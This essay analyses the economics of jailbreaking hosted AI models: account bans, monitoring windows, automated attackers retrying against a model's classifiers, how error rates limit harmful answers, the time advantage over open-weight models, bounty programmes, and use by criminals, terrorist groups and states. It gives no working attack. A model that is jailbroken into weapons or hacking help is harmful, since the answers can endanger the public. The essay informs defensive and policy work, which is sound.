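Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic for its most capable models, so it can study a jailbreak after the fact and look for other accounts using it. It can then ban those accounts and change the classifier for everyone at once, because users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The iPhone exploits Coruna and DarkSword, by contrast, kept working on phones whose owners hadn't updated.

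How much a ban hurts an attacker depends on the price of a new account. Suppose an attacker makes 500 attempts, and each has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker will lose five accounts on average. At $20 each, replacing them costs $100, which hardly matters. If every account needs a verified business identity that costs $5,000 to fake, replacing them costs $25,000, which adds seriously to the cost of developing the jailbreak.

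Monitoring also reduces N, the number of targets an attacker reaches before a fix. The gang in the example could have used a weak open-weight model instead, so it needed more than 100 targets to make a jailbreak worthwhile. If Anthropic noticed and blocked the jailbreak after 80 targets, the gang would be $18,000 worse off than if it had not attempted the jailbreak. Early detection is a much smaller risk for an attacker who needs only one success.

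Rapid updates have limits too. Blocking one technique can leave a closely related one open, and on Anthropic's scale, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to rate a jailbreak higher. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start work on temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports at all hours.

### Retrying is cheap, but judging the answer may not be

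Attackers can automate jailbreak attempts. In an internal test by Anthropic, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were very simple, and Anthropic hadn't yet seen an attack succeed on more complex and realistic ones. But Franco (2026) found that an attacking model working without a human expert could cheaply get harmful answers from Fable 5 within one or two rounds of refinement.

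A jailbroken model's harmful answer may still be wrong. An attacker can run hacking code on a test machine, see within seconds whether it works, and ask the model to correct it if it doesn't. Nobody can check instructions for growing a pathogen that way. A mistake may show up only after weeks in a laboratory, and some mistakes could kill the person making them.

Small error rates matter a lot in long procedures. To use invented numbers, if a procedure has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy to 85% per step, which is the sort of drop it might cause, that chance falls to about 20%. A specialist would spot many of the bad steps. A novice could ask ten times and keep the majority answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

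Anthropic's scale lowers a jailbreak's score for capability gain if the jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

Retrying is therefore a bigger threat in cybersecurity than in biology, and cybersecurity was already the harder of the two to defend.

### How long a jailbreak keeps its value

Once an open-weight model can do what an attacker wants, the attacker has little reason to jailbreak a hosted model for the same task. The attacker can run the open-weight model in private, and no provider can ban them or recall the model, so it may be the better choice even if it is slightly less capable.

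In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. An attacker who finds a jailbreak one month after a new closed model's release might therefore have five or six months before a free open-weight model catches up, unless the company blocks the jailbreak first. The estimate describes general performance on cyber tasks, so open-weight models could take more or less time to match a particular skill.

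Someone who can jailbreak each new model as it comes out stays six to seven months ahead of everyone who relies on open weights. That lead could be valuable for exploiting flaws before anyone fixes them, and worth almost nothing for writing phishing messages, which models could do well years ago.

A perfect safeguard on a hosted model could keep a new hacking ability from the general public for roughly the same six or seven months, which defenders can use to find and fix flaws. That is probably enough time for a browser maker with automatic updates, but it isn't enough for open-source maintainers, who already have a backlog of several years.

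### Report it, publish it or sell it

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak has to decide what to do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. After the suspension, Anthropic set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is open to anyone and lets people publish their findings once they have agreed the timing, but unlike Apple's bounties for iPhone exploits, it pays nothing.

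Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A company can fix a jailbreak quickly only if it knows about it. If the company doesn't pay for reports and might not answer them, people have more reason to sell the jailbreak or post it online, where other attackers can use it for free. Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid ways to report jailbreaks could push some people towards a black market.

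### Casual misusers, criminals and states

**Casual misusers** usually copy a published jailbreak rather than develop one, so D is close to zero, and they give up if it doesn't work. Good classifiers and quick fixes usually stop them on the best-defended models. But they seldom need the best model, and others are easier to break. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining only simple, public techniques.

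The same methods are available to people with much worse intentions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. The reports suggest that the group thinks jailbreaking is worth its time, but they don't establish that members learned anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

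The severity scale fits such a group badly. Anthropic gives the top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that matches or speeds up experts. That makes sense for hacking, where experts cause most of the serious damage. But if someone with no training wants to kill a lot of people, the most dangerous help could be help that an expert would find basic. Such a person may also need to succeed only once, so a ban the following week would come too late. The best protections in that case are blocking the answer and the group's inability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

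**Criminal groups** are closest to the gang in the example. They can test their results, they care about profit, and they have plenty of other tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. But Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a Claude model weaker than Fable to lock up an entire test machine with ransomware. For extortion like this, a jailbreak of the newest model adds little. It adds more for a group that wants to find new flaws in well-protected software, but that group would also lose the most if a monitor detected its activity.

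**States** are the attackers most able to benefit from a universal jailbreak, because they can pay for the expert time it takes and they employ people who can judge the answers. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, which the most capable models could speed up.

A state also has unusual reasons to avoid a hosted model. Every request would pass through an American company that keeps the traffic for 30 days and works with the US government, so an intelligence service could reveal its targets and methods by asking for help. It can instead train its own models or run open-weight ones in private, if it accepts being some months behind. Anthropic has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by using its answers to train competing models in authoritarian countries. A successful copy would give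 a state much of what it wants from a jailbreak, without an American company watching how it uses the model.
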